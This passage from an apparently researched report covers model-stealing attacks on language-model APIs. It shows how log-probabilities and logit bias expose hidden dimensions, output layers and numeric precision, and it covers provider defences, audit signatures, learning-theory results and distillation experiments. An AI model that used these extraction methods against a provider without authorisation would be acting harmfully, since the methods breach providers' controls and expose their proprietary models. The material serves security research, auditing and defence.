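OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and their copies had errors below 0.0007 after alignment with the real weights. Extracting ada's full layer took fewer than 20 million queries, and the researchers estimated that each gpt-3.5-turbo model would take fewer than 400 million. They could also tell from the singular values of ada and babbage which of two common methods each model used to rescale its internal state.

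Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of log-probabilities in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted replies would explain the excess. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion for each token. It could have many more in total if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parameters on any one token.

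### Numerical precision from 20 log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can also reveal how a provider runs its model. Computers store numbers in formats of different precision. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 uses 16, which saves memory but allows only 65,536 different values. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed how to identify the format of a model's logits from a single query.

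The interface converts logits to log-probabilities by subtracting the same constant from every logit in a reply, which hides the logits' original number format. To find the constant, the attacker guesses that the first logit is one of BF16's 65,536 values. Each guess implies a constant, which the attacker adds to the other 19 log-probabilities to check whether they also become BF16 values. In one example, a constant of 3.137399 turns −1.012399 into 2.125 and −2.371774 into 0.765625, both of which BF16 can represent exactly. A wrong constant almost never works for all 20 tokens, so a constant that does is very likely correct. If none works, the attacker tries another format. The whole search takes milliseconds.

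Zhang, Rando and colleagues found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They could not confirm these results independently. The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones, because a provider that rescaled BF16 logits in FP32 before softmax would also appear to use FP32.

Knowing the format helps a rival very little, and a provider could defeat the method by adding random noise to the log-probabilities. The method could be more useful to customers, who could check whether a provider had switched to a cheaper, less precise setup without telling them.

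### Leaks as a way to audit providers

Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should consider leaving such leaks open, because outsiders can use them to hold a provider to account. Every list of logits from the toy model is a mixture of the same two columns. A different model would mix different columns, so the set of possible lists works like a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-70M saved during training. An output from one version matched only that version's signature, and not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

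An auditor who queries a model regularly could use the signature to work out what its provider has changed. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has changed the output layer. The auditor could also compare signatures to catch a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could escape detection by retraining the model slightly.

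They judged that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, since learning the hidden dimension does not help a competitor improve its own model. The harm is small, but the audits they proposed need thousands of full lists of logits, so repeating them is expensive.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheaper test for changes. The test requests a single output token and compares average log-probabilities over time. It needs an interface that returns log-probabilities, and unlike the signature, it doesn't identify what kind of change the provider made.

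### Proposed defences

Removing logit bias would stop the 2024 attacks, but customers would lose a useful setting. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens. Their arithmetic shows that this would work only if the interface calculated log-probabilities before applying the ban. Otherwise, banning "sofa" would raise the log-probability of "mat" from −0.44 to −0.18, and the attacker could again calculate that "sofa" had a probability of 0.236.

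A provider could instead refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both makes the attack ten times cheaper, so refusing such requests would raise its cost but not prevent it. They also considered limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt. To stop attackers from splitting the work among accounts, the provider would have to pool records of all customers' queries, which would create privacy risks. Adding noise to the logits would make extraction less accurate but also make the outputs less useful.

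A developer could also change the model by splitting the output layer in two and putting a nonlinear step between the halves, so that the logits no longer had a low rank. But the inner layer would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would need more than 10 billion weights. Finlayson and colleagues pointed to existing model designs that avoid the low-rank limit, although a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

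Misleading the attacker is much easier. Carlini and colleagues added fake dimensions to GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise too faint to noticeably affect the model's predictions. The model then appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI kept both logit bias and log-probabilities but stopped the bias from changing the log-probabilities it returned. A user reported the change in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dating it to 3 March 2024 and saying that a bias still affected which token the model chose. Carlini and colleagues confirm that OpenAI made the change after they told the company about their attack.

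The bias-only attack still worked in principle, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to combine it with the log-probability of the top token. If "moon" needs a bias of 5 to overtake "mat", and "mat" has a log-probability of −0.44, then "moon" has one of −5.44. An attacker has to search for that bias separately for each token, so OpenAI's changes meant the attack required more queries but did not prevent it. OpenAI's current help page still lists logit bias as available on supported models.

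Finlayson and colleagues warned against relying on that expense. Once an attacker has enough full lists to know a model's signature, they can calculate the rest of a new list from a small share of its logits. In the toy case, the logits for "mat" and "sofa" give the other three. With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 3.7 queries per logit, each new list would take about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000. One attacker could also publish the signature for others to use.

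The change did even less to hinder distillation. A user in another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noted that the interface now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. A distiller matching the teacher's probabilities mainly needs those of the most likely tokens, and could now get more of them per position without using logit bias. OpenAI's change was therefore a defence against parameter extraction, and it is weak evidence that the company was trying to stop distillation at the time.

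Carlini and colleagues say that Google also changed its interface, but they don't describe how. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer moving from OpenAI to Gemini asked Google for logit bias. The request suggests that Gemini's interface lacked the setting, but it isn't evidence that Google had removed it in response to the attack.

### Later attacks

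Later researchers looked for attacks that would work on more restricted interfaces. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed that users can't set logit bias and see only the log-probability of the token the model picks. They describe these restrictions as normal for commercial interfaces, which is too broad because OpenAI still documents logit bias.

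The NightVision attack uses odd strings of characters from many scripts as prompts, because a model that wasn't trained on such text spreads its probability over many tokens. The attacker repeats each prompt up to a million times and records the log-probability of every token that appears. The log-probabilities of tokens that appear for nearly all the prompts form a matrix, and its singular values give an estimate of the model's hidden dimension.

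NightVision's estimates of the dimension were off by 23% on average across 32 open models, and four were exactly right. To get within 30% of the true dimension, it needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' attack. It typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost an attacker $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens.

If an interface restricts log-probabilities but keeps logit bias, attackers can still recover information about the logits. Earlier attacks could recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor the winning token. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding reveals this shared offset. In FP32, the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at 32. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker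 adds 2 to the first and slightly more than 4 to the second. Both sums round to 32, and the first token can win the tie. If both logits had been 0.125 lower, the sums would have fallen below 32, where the finer spacing preserves the small excess, and the second token would have won.

Under their assumptions, at most 52 such queries recover the exact logits of two tokens. Those logits, combined with the differences between logits that earlier attacks recover, give the exact logit of every token. Chen and Gong used only the tokens returned by a small open model to recover its 512 × 64 output layer, again up to an unknown transformation. Their search for exact logits also worked on all 128 prompts they tried with each of three widely used programs for running models. The attack needs logits to stay the same when the attacker repeats a request, and Finlayson and colleagues did not find this stability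 in OpenAI's interface in 2024. A provider can suppress the leak by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, recovered approximate output layers of open models from full rankings of the vocabulary, without any probabilities. A provider can prevent this by returning only a short enough list of top tokens. Such a list can still serve as a signature, so auditors could identify the model without the provider exposing its output layer. But the list may have to be far longer than the 20 tokens OpenAI documents. For one output of the open model Olmo 3 8B, the researchers needed the order of 2,481 tokens to distinguish the model from a version with further training.

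All these later experiments used open models, so they show what an interface of a given design would leak but not what an attacker could get from a particular company today.

### What an attacker gains

The output layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, which has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. It cannot answer questions without the other layers, which compute the internal state from the prompt. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to those layers, because they are not linear, and knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. The hidden dimension might help a rival estimate what the model costs to run. The next section covers the separate theoretical question of whether an attacker could learn a model's whole behaviour from its logits.

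Full lists of logits are more useful for distillation than the layer itself, because a student can train on the probabilities they give. But collecting them this way takes a very large number of queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that an interface like OpenAI's before March 2024 would require about 800 queries for the full list at one token position, even with the signature already known. A training set of a million tokens would then take 800 million queries, 50 times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. A distiller who trains on text instead gets a whole reply, often hundreds of tokens long, from a single query.

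## What theory says about learning a model from its probabilities

Learning theorists study whether an attacker could reproduce a model's whole behaviour from its replies without recovering its weights. Recent theorems show this is possible for an idealized class of models if the interface returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They establish less about an interface that returns only text.

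### How many samples replace one log-probability

Suppose a token has a probability *p* of 1%, and a user who sees only text estimates it by counting how often the token appears in *n* replies. The typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is:

relative error = square root of ((1 − p) / (n × p))

Estimating a token probability of 0.01 with a relative standard error of 10% takes *n* = 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 samples. With that many samples, the estimate falls within 10% of the true value only about two times in three, and 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many. One response with log-probabilities gives the value directly, as long as the token is on the returned list.

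Rarer tokens take more samples to estimate. In the cat example, "mat" takes 56 samples and "moon" about 23,000, while a one-in-a-million token would take 100 million. Raising the temperature to 2 only halves the number for "moon", to about 11,500. "Moon" appears about eight times as often, but converting back to a temperature of 1 involves squaring the probabilities, which roughly doubles the relative error, and offsetting that takes about four times as many samples.

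These figures are for measuring one token's probability at one position. A distiller rarely needs to do that, because sampling errors average out over many training replies. The 9,900 figure therefore doesn't mean that distilling without log-probabilities takes 9,900 times as many queries.

### Low logit rank

To prove that an attacker can learn a whole model, theorists have to assume something about the model's structure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proposed an assumption that can be tested on real models.

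A language model's logits can be arranged in a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token given the prompt and the continuation. For example, in the row for "The cat sat on the", one column holds the logit of "purred" after the continuation "mat and". The researchers shift the logits at each position so that they average zero.

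A model has logit rank *d* if no table of this kind has a rank above *d*. A list of *d* numbers then captures everything about a prompt that affects any later text, and each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. Low logit rank is a much stronger property than the low rank of the output layer, which concerns only the next token and doesn't imply low logit rank.

The full table is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues built parts of it for five open models, with up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. None of these parts had exactly low rank, but their singular values shrank steadily. In OLMo-7B, the *i*-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1 / *i*^0.54.

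When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank can approximate the table to a given relative accuracy however large the table grows, but below 0.5 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. Most of the exponents were only slightly above 0.5 and tended to fall a little as the tables grew, so the evidence for the full table is suggestive at best. Training clearly creates some structure, though, since OLMo-1B had an exponent of 0.37 before training.

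The researchers also used the structure to generate text. They expressed a prompt as a weighted sum of nonsense prompts made of shuffled tokens, then generated its continuation by combining only OLMo-1B's logits for the nonsense prompts. For a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, the continuations mentioned the station's owner and the towns it broadcast to. They still had to query the model on the original prompt to find the weights.

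### Learning a model from its logits

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, proves that an algorithm can learn any model close enough to low logit rank. The algorithm queries a logit oracle, an interface that accepts any text and returns the log-probability of every possible next token. The number of queries grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the text length, the rank, the vocabulary size and the desired accuracy.

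The algorithm samples prompts from the teacher and keeps a short list of test continuations. It reads the teacher's logits for each prompt followed by each continuation, then picks a small set of basis prompts whose logits can be combined to reproduce those of nearly all the other prompts. To predict the next token of a new text, it finds the weights that express the text in terms of the basis prompts and applies them to the basis prompts' logits.

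A combination that matches the teacher on the short list may fail on other continuations, and there are too many to try. The algorithm samples new texts from the teacher and checks its predictions on them. When a prediction is wrong, it adds that continuation to the list and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the list had missed. A table of rank *d* has only *d* independent directions, so the number of failures at each position is roughly proportional to *d*. Once the checks pass, the copy can generate text without the teacher.

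Errors in the weights could also compound from token to token, growing exponentially with the length of the text. To prevent this, the algorithm solves for the weights at all positions together and limits each weight to a magnitude of at most 2.

Combining logits in this way can make very rare tokens important. Suppose a model with two tokens has logits of (40, 0) after one prompt and (40, 20) after another. It picks the first token almost every time in both cases, so a million samples would not reveal the difference, though exact logits would. If a later step divides the logits by 40, they become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the second token's probability is 27% after the first prompt and 38% after the second.

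Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Why random samples may not be enough

The argument that probabilities help a learner looks strongest when the comparison is with a learner who sees only random samples of the model's text and can't choose prompts. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn every model from such samples, even when the models are limited to a logit rank of two.

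The reason is a problem called noisy parity. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then a final bit. The final bit is 1 if a secret subset of the 100 positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise, but the model gets it wrong 10% of the time. Partway through a text, the earlier bits affect the rest only through whether the number of ones in the secret positions so far is odd or even. The table therefore has at most two different rows, and its rank is at most two.

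If the model made no errors, each text would give one equation about the secret subset, and ordinary algebra would solve the puzzle after little more than 100 texts. This method fails because of the errors. A few hundred texts would still contain enough information to identify the subset, but testing every possibility would mean checking 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30. Nobody knows a polynomial-time solution, and it is a standard assumption in cryptography that none exists.

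A logit oracle makes the puzzle easy. The attacker submits 100 zeros and finds that the final bit has a 10% chance of being 1. If changing the first zero to a one raises that chance to 90%, the first position belongs to the subset. Testing every position this way takes 101 queries.

### Choosing prompts without seeing probabilities

Unlike random samples, the logit oracle lets the attacker choose the text and see the probabilities. In the parity puzzle, choosing the text is enough to find the secret subset, even if the probabilities are hidden. An attacker who saw only the final bit could submit each of the 101 inputs 15 times and take the majority result for each. This would take 1,515 queries instead of 101, with about a 0.3% chance of any mistake.

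Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved a more general result for this kind of access. In their conditional query model, the attacker chooses the beginning of a text and receives one random continuation. The attacker has to repeat the query to estimate the next-token probabilities, which a logit oracle would return directly. This access resembles a text-only interface that lets users write the start of the model's reply.

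Their theorem also uses a table of prompts and continuations, but each entry is the probability of a whole continuation instead of a logit. If that table has low rank, a polynomial number of conditional queries is enough to learn the model. The theorem covers hidden Markov models, an early type of language model that can also encode noisy parities.

However, low rank in probabilities describes modern language models poorly. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. Each of the 1,048,576 possible beginnings has its own continuation, so the probability table has rank 1,048,576. But a model with a logit rank of at most 21 can approximate this behaviour as closely as desired. According to Golowich and colleagues, prompts sampled from real models also have continuations that barely overlap, which rules out a low rank in probabilities.

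Researchers don't yet know whether conditional queries are enough to learn models with low *logit* rank. The attacker could estimate the logits by sampling, but the work required by the known method grows exponentially with the size of the logits. If shifted logits can range from −10 to 10, the guarantee includes a factor of *e*^20, or about 485 million.

A user who can raise the temperature can avoid this exponential number of queries. A high enough temperature shrinks all the logits to 1 or less, so every token appears often enough to measure, and the number of queries stays polynomial. A provider that hides log-probabilities therefore has a reason to restrict temperature too. Anthropic's newest models don't accept temperature changes and never return the rarest tokens, which blocks this method.

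Golowich and colleagues note that, at a fixed temperature, a sufficiently accurate learning algorithm would also solve what appears to be an open problem about learning certain yes-or-no functions. That suggests such an algorithm would be hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists. So theory has not established that hiding log-probabilities makes it infeasible for an attacker who can choose prompts to learn a model.

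### When the steps are hidden

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) compares learning from every step a model generates with learning from only the final output, as when reasoning is hidden. It constructs a class of models in which each full trace reveals many hidden settings at once, while each final output gives only a weak hint about one of them. For a trace of *M* steps and a target error of ε, a learner without traces needs roughly *M* / ε times as many samples. With 100 steps and a target error of 0.01, that is about 10,000 times as many, ignoring constant factors.

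This is close to a query ratio for hiding traces, but it applies only to models designed to make the final output as uninformative as possible. Real models' answers often include part of the derivation, as in GPT-5.4 mini's reply to the vector question. The learner in this comparison also works from samples and can't ask follow-up questions.

### From the theorems to real models

No closed interface described so far offers a logit oracle. The theorem requires values for the whole vocabulary, far more than the 20 log-probabilities per position that OpenAI returns at most. It also requires them after texts that the algorithm chooses, including some made by joining the beginning of one sampled text to the end of another.

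Even with this access, the guaranteed number of queries is far too large to be useful. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Golowich and colleagues give a bound of:

T^13 × d^4 × V^4 / ε^4

Here *T* is the length of the text in tokens, *d* the rank, *V* the vocabulary size and ε the allowed error. For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 32,000 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 10^60 queries. The length alone contributes a factor of 10^26. The bound is an upper limit, and the TinyStories demonstration suggests that simpler versions can work with far fewer queries, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how many an attack would need.

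Real models also fall far short of the theorem's main condition. The average error of the low-rank approximation has to be below about *d*^−9.5, where *d* is the rank. For a rank of 1,000, that is less than 10^−28. In the researchers' measurements on OLMo2-1B, the error shrank only as *d*^−0.1, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. They acknowledge this gap and don't know whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on *d*. For now, the theorem doesn't apply to the models that motivated it, although the researchers consider low logit rank a reasonable approximation of them.

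The hardness result is also difficult to apply, because it rules out only an efficient algorithm that can learn *every* model of low logit rank from random samples. Noisy parity is an example chosen because it is hard to learn, and ordinary language may be much easier. OLMo-1B developed its approximate low-rank structure early in training, from text and without a teacher's probabilities. But the first stage of its training alone used about 4 trillion tokens, so probabilities could still greatly reduce the data needed, even where text is enough.

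The theorems also require fidelity to the teacher's probabilities, while most distillers only want accuracy. The theorems define success by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to any set of texts. It ranges from 0 for an exact copy to 1 for two models that never write the same text. A student that always solved the divisor problem correctly, but never in wording the teacher would use, would have a distance of 1 on that problem.

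## Experiments that train students on probabilities and on generated text

Training experiments can measure how much skill a student loses when its developer sees the teacher's text but not its probabilities, a question the theorems leave open. The loss depends heavily on how the developer uses the text.

### Soft targets on 3% of the data

The classic evidence for the value of probabilities comes from speech recognition. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a network on about 700 million examples to label each moment of a recording with one of 14,000 sound units. It got 58.9% of test labels right.

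They then trained the same network on 3% of the examples. With the correct labels alone, its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply because it was memorising its small training set. With the fully trained network's probabilities, called soft targets, it reached 57.0% and stayed there. Reaching 57.0% with labels alone would have taken more than 3% of the examples but fewer than all of them, so soft targets reduced the data needed by a factor between 1 and 33.

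In a test on handwritten digits, a student trained without any 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected its bias against that answer. The student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, which gave 3 a higher probability when an image looked a little like a 3.

These factors don't carry over directly to language models. The speech network trained without soft targets got one label per example and started with no knowledge of speech. Someone distilling a language model without log-probabilities gets whole replies, can request more, and usually starts with a student that already writes well.

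### What a top-K list leaves undetermined

Commercial interfaces that return probabilities return only a short list of them. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out how much such a list leaves open. Suppose an interface shows the raw logits of the K likeliest tokens in a vocabulary of V. Each hidden token's logit could be anything up to the lowest one shown, so many full distributions fit the list. The largest total variation distance between any two of them is:

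U = (V − K) × exp(lowest logit shown) / [sum of exp(logit) over shown tokens + (V − K) × exp(lowest logit shown)]

A value of 0 means that the list determines the whole distribution, and a value near 1 means that it leaves almost everything open.

For the cat prompt, the top two logits are 4 and 3, and their exponentials add up to 74.68. Each of the three hidden tokens has a logit of at most 3, so together they add at most 3 × 20.09 = 60.26. U is therefore 60.26 / (74.68 + 60.26) = 0.447, and the combined probability of "floor", "roof" and "moon" could be anywhere from 0 to 44.7%.

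Log-probabilities allow a much narrower range of distributions because softmax has already divided by the total. For the cat prompt, they fix the three hidden tokens' combined probability at 12.3%, so the largest possible distance falls to 0.123.

The difference is greater in a real vocabulary. If the lowest token shown has a hundred-thousandth of the weight of the whole list, 150,000 hidden tokens of that weight would together outweigh the list. Nie and colleagues tested a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and found that, with 20 tokens shown, the average distance was 0.908 for raw logits and 0.176 for log-probabilities. The smaller figure applies to OpenAI's interface, which returns log-probabilities.

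Even the 0.176 figure applies only to an attacker who knows nothing about the hidden tokens. An attacker who knows the output layer can calculate the rest of the distribution, but only from a list one token longer than the hidden dimension. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) confirmed on seven open models that a list of this length is enough. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list would need 4,097 tokens, far more than the 20 that OpenAI documents.

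### Recovering a fine-tuned skill

Nie and colleagues then tested whether a student that sees more of the distribution also acquires more of the teacher's skill. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the original model and learned from the fine-tuned one in different ways:

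| Student learned from | Training text | Divergence from teacher | GSM8K accuracy | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K scores | Wikipedia | 1.183 | 15.3% | 28% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-K scores | GSM8K questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits | GSM8K questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56% |
| Teacher's written solutions | GSM8K | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96% |
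| Written solutions and logits | GSM8K and Wikipedia | 0.39 | 45.7% | 103% |

On GSM8K, students recovered 12% of the gain when trained on top-K scores, 56% on full logits and 96% on generated reasoning, but they did not all train on the same text. The students in the fourth and fifth rows trained on the teacher's predictions for the text of the questions, which contains none of the teacher's solutions. For the divisor problem, such a student would learn which word the teacher predicts after "Find the greatest common", but not what the teacher writes after "1071 − 2 × 462 =". The student that recovered 96% trained on 2,000 complete solutions.

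A real interface returns log-probabilities along with the reply, so a distiller who loses access to them still has the written solutions. The last two rows come closest to testing the effect of hiding log-probabilities. Adding logits to the written solutions raised accuracy by 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point across three runs. The student with logits also trained on extra text, so the logits may account for less than the full gain.

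### Why a close match may transfer little skill

The student that learned full logits on Wikipedia text came very close to the teacher's probabilities but recovered only 15% of the teacher's gain. Nie and colleagues measured the divergence between the two on Wikipedia text as well, where few tokens require arithmetic, so a student can match the teacher on almost every token and still differ at the steps that solve a problem.

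Small differences also accumulate over a long solution. A student that picks the teacher's token 99% of the time has a 37% chance of matching the teacher for 100 tokens in a row. Some mismatches are harmless, but one wrong number can make the rest of the solution wrong.

The student trained on top-K scores from Wikipedia text had a higher divergence than the student with no teacher, but it still recovered 28% of the gain. Nie and colleagues found that, with 20 tokens shown, a student trained with this method agreed with the teacher on the most likely token 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a method that matched the probabilities more closely. In the GSM8K test, each model always wrote its most likely token, so errors in the rest of the distribution had no direct effect.

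Results for programming were quite different. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model on short Python tasks, raising its success rate from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students recovered 46% of that gain from top-K scores, 44% from full logits and all of it from generated programs. Full logits did not have the large advantage they had in mathematics, so the mathematics figures of 12% and 56% are poor guides to what top-K limits achieve in general.

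The experiment also leaves open whether its results would hold for a leading model. The 0.6-billion-parameter teacher had the same architecture and starting weights as its students and differed from them only by a short round of fine-tuning. Although 2,000 solutions were enough to repeat this fine-tuning, 2,000 replies might not transfer skills that a leading model acquired over a much longer training run. The students were also as large as their teacher, while a rival's student may be too small to learn everything its teacher can do. The teacher's reasoning was short and fully visible, so the experiment can't show how much hiding a long trace would hinder distillation.

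Nie and colleagues tried one larger teacher, with 1.7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. Students trained on its top 20 scores came no closer to its probabilities than a student trained without a teacher, while full logits helped slightly. They did not measure the students' skills in that test.

### Training on only the top few probabilities

Developers who distill their own models often keep only the top few probabilities at each position because storing all of them takes too much space. Their experiments show what a distiller could do with only those few probabilities.

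Ghita and Desai (2026) distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B on 536,258 examples with reasoning traces in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its top 15 tokens at each position scored 0.477 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.474 for students trained on the whole vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The top 15 tokens had at least 99% of the teacher's probability at 93% of positions, which left little to learn from the rest. Short lists of top tokens also worked as well as the full vocabulary when the training data contained answers without traces, which is closer to what a distiller gets from a closed model.

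However, every student in the main experiment scored lower than Qwen3-1.7B had before distillation. The experiment therefore shows that shortening the list did no additional harm, but it is weaker evidence about whether 15 probabilities can transfer a new skill.

Short lists can also omit a token that matters. Ghita and Desai had to add the markers that open and close Qwen3's reasoning to every list, because students trained without them often never finished reasoning. In the Nemotron Nano model family, students failed to write the closing marker after training on lists of 13 or 26 tokens, but did well with lists of 131. A limit of 20 tokens could cause similar trouble for some distillers, though they could add the missing marker by hand if they noticed the problem.

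How a student is trained on a short list of probabilities also matters. In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with a larger one as its teacher. When the student was given only the top 12 probabilities, it predicted text worse than a student with no teacher (a loss of 2.87 against 2.81). With all probabilities, the loss was 2.75. The simple method treats every missing token as impossible. For the cat prompt, a student that saw only the top two tokens would learn probabilities of 0.731 for "mat" and 0.269 for "sofa", and never to write "floor".

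Giving the leftover probability to the token that came next in the training text fixed most of this, recovering 73% of the benefit of the full distribution with 20 tokens. Sampling tokens from the teacher's probabilities worked even better. An average of 12 different tokens per position matched the full distribution, and an average of 2.4 lowered the loss to 2.77. A text-only interface already returns such samples, but only one per position in each reply.

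Ghita and Desai avoided the false zeros by comparing teacher and student only on the listed tokens, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to add up to 1. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that this comparison ignores how much probability the student gives to other tokens. A student that gave "mat" 6.4%, "sofa" 2.4% and other tokens the remaining 91% would match the teacher's ratio of "mat" to "sofa" and get a perfect score.

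In one experiment, students trained on lists of 256 tokens assigned 7.8% of their probability to unlisted tokens, compared with 4.7% for students trained on the whole vocabulary and 2.2% for the teacher. Training on ordinary text at the same time made the gap about four times smaller. Shortening the list mattered less than the pairing of teacher and student.

Tool use may be an exception. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* describes training with a teacher interface that returns a list of 32 tokens, where the student gets no direct correction for any token outside the list. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a finding that lists like this can contain 99.99% of the teacher's probability and still lack tokens that determine whether or how a model calls a tool. If a student wrongly gives high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher, the list will omit the token for which the student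 most needs correction.

### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text that the student writes, depends much more on log-probabilities. Thinking Machines used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated from the trend in earlier training that training on teacher text would have taken about 1.6 million prompts to make the same gain. The student wrote four solutions per prompt, so the teacher graded about 308,000 solutions, roughly a fifth of the number of replies it would have had to write by that estimate.

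This grading is hard to get from a closed model. OpenAI's archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) already described log-probabilities only for the model's own output, so a distiller would need a separate request to grade each token of the student's text. If solutions averaged 1,000 tokens, grading 308,000 of them would take 308 million requests.

The limit on how many log-probabilities an interface returns per position is a smaller obstacle. *SWE-OPD* (2026), on training models for programming, found that the student's own top four tokens accounted for 98.4% of the teacher's probability late in training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that in successful runs the tokens that both models ranked highly contained 97% to 99% of the probability, and that training on those tokens alone worked as well as using the student's whole top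 list. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that needs only the teacher's top tokens at each position. An interface that scored submitted text and returned 20 log-probabilities per position would probably be enough for on-policy distillation. If an interface returns log-probabilities only for its own output, on-policy distillation is already very expensive, so removing them hinders it only slightly more.

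Full access to a stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. Li and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They then trained it on the probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. The student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning.

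### Substitutes that need only text

A distiller without log-probabilities can reward the student with the scores of a discriminator, a separate judge trained to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that a perfect discriminator's score for a reply would be:

score = log(teacher's probability of the reply / student's probability of the reply) + a constant for the prompt

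This is the grade that on-policy distillation calculates from log-probabilities, added up over the whole reply. If a student gives every token a probability of 0.2 and replies to the cat prompt with one word, a perfect discriminator would score "sofa" 4 points above "moon", as the teacher's log-probabilities would. A real discriminator has to estimate the grade from samples.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* tested this method with 200,000 replies from GPT-5-Chat and used GPT-4o to score the results. A student with 7 billion parameters started at 48.7, and the teacher scored 51.7. Plain training on the replies raised the student to 49.2, closing 17% of the gap. Adding the discriminator, with the same replies, raised it to 50.8, closing 70%. The discriminator has to keep learning as the student changes. When the researchers froze it, the student learned within about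 300 steps to get high scores from it with replies of up to 1,300 tokens.

Ma and colleagues improved the method by also training the discriminator on older student replies, so that it could still detect earlier mistakes. They reused 192,014 replies from the teacher, GPT-5 Chat, without querying it again. Their students scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than students trained with the original method.

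These gains are in general conversation, where style can influence the judge. On contest mathematics, the discriminator helped much less. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, used GPT-5.2-chat to teach a 4-billion-parameter student. The discriminator raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME from 24.2% to 27.5%. When the teacher instead listed criteria for each problem and checked the student's solutions against them, the score reached 65.0%.

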